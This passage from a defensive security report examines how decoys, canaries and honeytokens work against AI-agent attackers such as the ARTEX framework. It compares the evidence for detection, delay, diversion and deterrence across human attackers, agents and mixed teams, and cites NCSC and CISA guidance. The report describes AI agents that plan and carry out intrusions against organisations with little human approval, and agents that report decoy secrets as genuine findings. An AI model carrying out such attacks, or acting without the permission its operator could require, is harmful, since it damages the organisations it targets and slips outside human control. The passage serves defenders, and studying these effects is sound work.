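Most experiments on agents leave the agent alone from start to finish, but real attackers can stay involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that a person using ARTEX chooses the target, and a model turns the assignment into goals that the program can check. Other agents plan and carry out the attack, and a reporting agent sends the person its findings with instructions for repeating them. Microsoft said in October that this happens "with little needed human interaction", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*.

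A human supervisor probably changes detection least, because the agent touches the canary before anyone reads its report. The effect on lead time depends on how closely the person supervises the agent. Suppose an agent would do damage 8 minutes after the first alert but has to ask for permission. If its operator takes 20 minutes to answer, the defender has 28 minutes. An operator can avoid this delay by letting the agent act without permission, and someone attacking hundreds of organisations at once has little choice but to do so.

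Close supervision could make deception of the agent less effective. An experienced operator may recognise a honeypot from the agent's report, or tell the agent beforehand what signs to look for, as Cordeiro and colleagues did with Rouxii. But the operator sees the network only through what the agent recorded. In Roh and colleagues' experiments, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 defended tasks. On 20 of those 30, it had exploited nothing, so the false finding was its main result. In five of the 30 reports, ARTEX correctly identified another item as a decoy, which might make an operator trust the rest of the report more.

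Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 defended runs, so not all agents share this weakness. Because the two attackers also had different instructions and ways of reporting, it's impossible to tell whether the model explains the difference.

A false finding can also outlast the run that produced it. ARTEX keeps a database of its findings, and in 147 of the 176 recorded runs its tools returned records from other tasks. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* mentions a similar practice in an earlier campaign, GTG-1002, where an agent kept track of the whole attack in text files. With such a memory, one fake password could mislead several later runs. But if the operator marks the password as a decoy once, every later run could avoid it.

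Human supervision of an AI agent matters most for deterrence, because only the human operator has anything to fear. No published experiment seems to have tested people and agents working together against decoys, so this is an inference from studies of each separately.

### What the published advice recommends

Governments began to recommend decoys more firmly in autumn 2026. In September, CISA published guidance on using them (Fadilpašić, 2026). According to Tracebit's *CISA's new decoy guidance*, the guidance places decoys alongside Zero Trust, an approach in which systems check every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Tracebit suggests starting with one canary and an alert that the team knows how to handle. Tracebit sells canaries, but its advice is modest and fits the evidence.

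Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the eight points of the NCSC's 24 November advice. Most concern ordinary security, such as knowing which systems face the internet, closing off those that don't need to, and fixing weaknesses in the rest. The last recommends placing honeytokens or tripwires where no legitimate user would go. The NCSC expects these to give early warning, use up an agent's time and attempts, and keep it away from real assets.

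The first of these three benefits has the best support. The others depend on how the defender builds the trap. An agent that has already found a real leak may never see a honeytoken placed elsewhere, as Ghifiardi's first study showed, and a honeytoken alone doesn't draw anyone away from a real machine. Microsoft recommends honeypots to divert agents from real systems, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*. Roh and colleagues diverted agents by controlling where the requests went, which takes much more work than planting a decoy.

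Putting bait where no legitimate user would go can also conflict with putting it where the attacker has to look. The site of a former leak meets both conditions when the legitimate users are human, but if a firm runs its own agents, they may go there too.

This advice may soon be out of date. The NCSC and Microsoft both observe that current attack programs are noisy, but the NCSC warns that later ones may be built for stealth. The Cloud Security Alliance says that deception will have to change along with them. Roth favours "defensive minimalism", which means keeping a plugin, long-lived password or outside connection only if there is a good reason for it. This would help deception too, because on a less cluttered network a decoy is easier to find, an innocent touch is easier to explain, and an attacker has fewer real targets to choose instead.

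Many firms may still not adopt deception. In *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, Zeltser (2026) writes that he has seen several waves of enthusiasm for it pass and hasn't found it required by major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies. He thinks its future depends on how much attention defenders can spare from problems that seem more urgent. The haulage firm's engineer would be right to patch the mail server first, but adding a canary key to the old debug page afterwards would take her very little effort.

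The table shows which of the four effects have evidence behind them for each kind of attacker. "Mixed teams" are people who supervise agents.

| Effect | People | Agents | Mixed teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | **Good evidence.** Every Tularosa tester facing decoys set off an alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. | **Good evidence**, if the bait is on the attacker's route. An agent with a real leak in front of it skipped the decoys. | **No direct evidence.** The agent's contact with bait should still raise an alert. |
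| Delay | **Some evidence.** Deceived Moonraker participants who finished the task took longer. | **Some evidence.** Staged encryption slowed one model greatly, but it still succeeded in every run. | **No evidence.** Waiting for approval might add to the delay. |
| Diversion | **Some evidence.** Tularosa testers aimed fewer commands at real machines when decoys were present. | **Good evidence**, if a router moves the agent to a copy. Bait alone didn't distract models on a questionnaire. | **No evidence.** |
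| Deterrence | **No direct evidence.** Clients pay testers to continue. | **Some evidence** of giving up. Several models stopped early after reading a false report. | **No evidence.** The operator would have to be the one deterred. |
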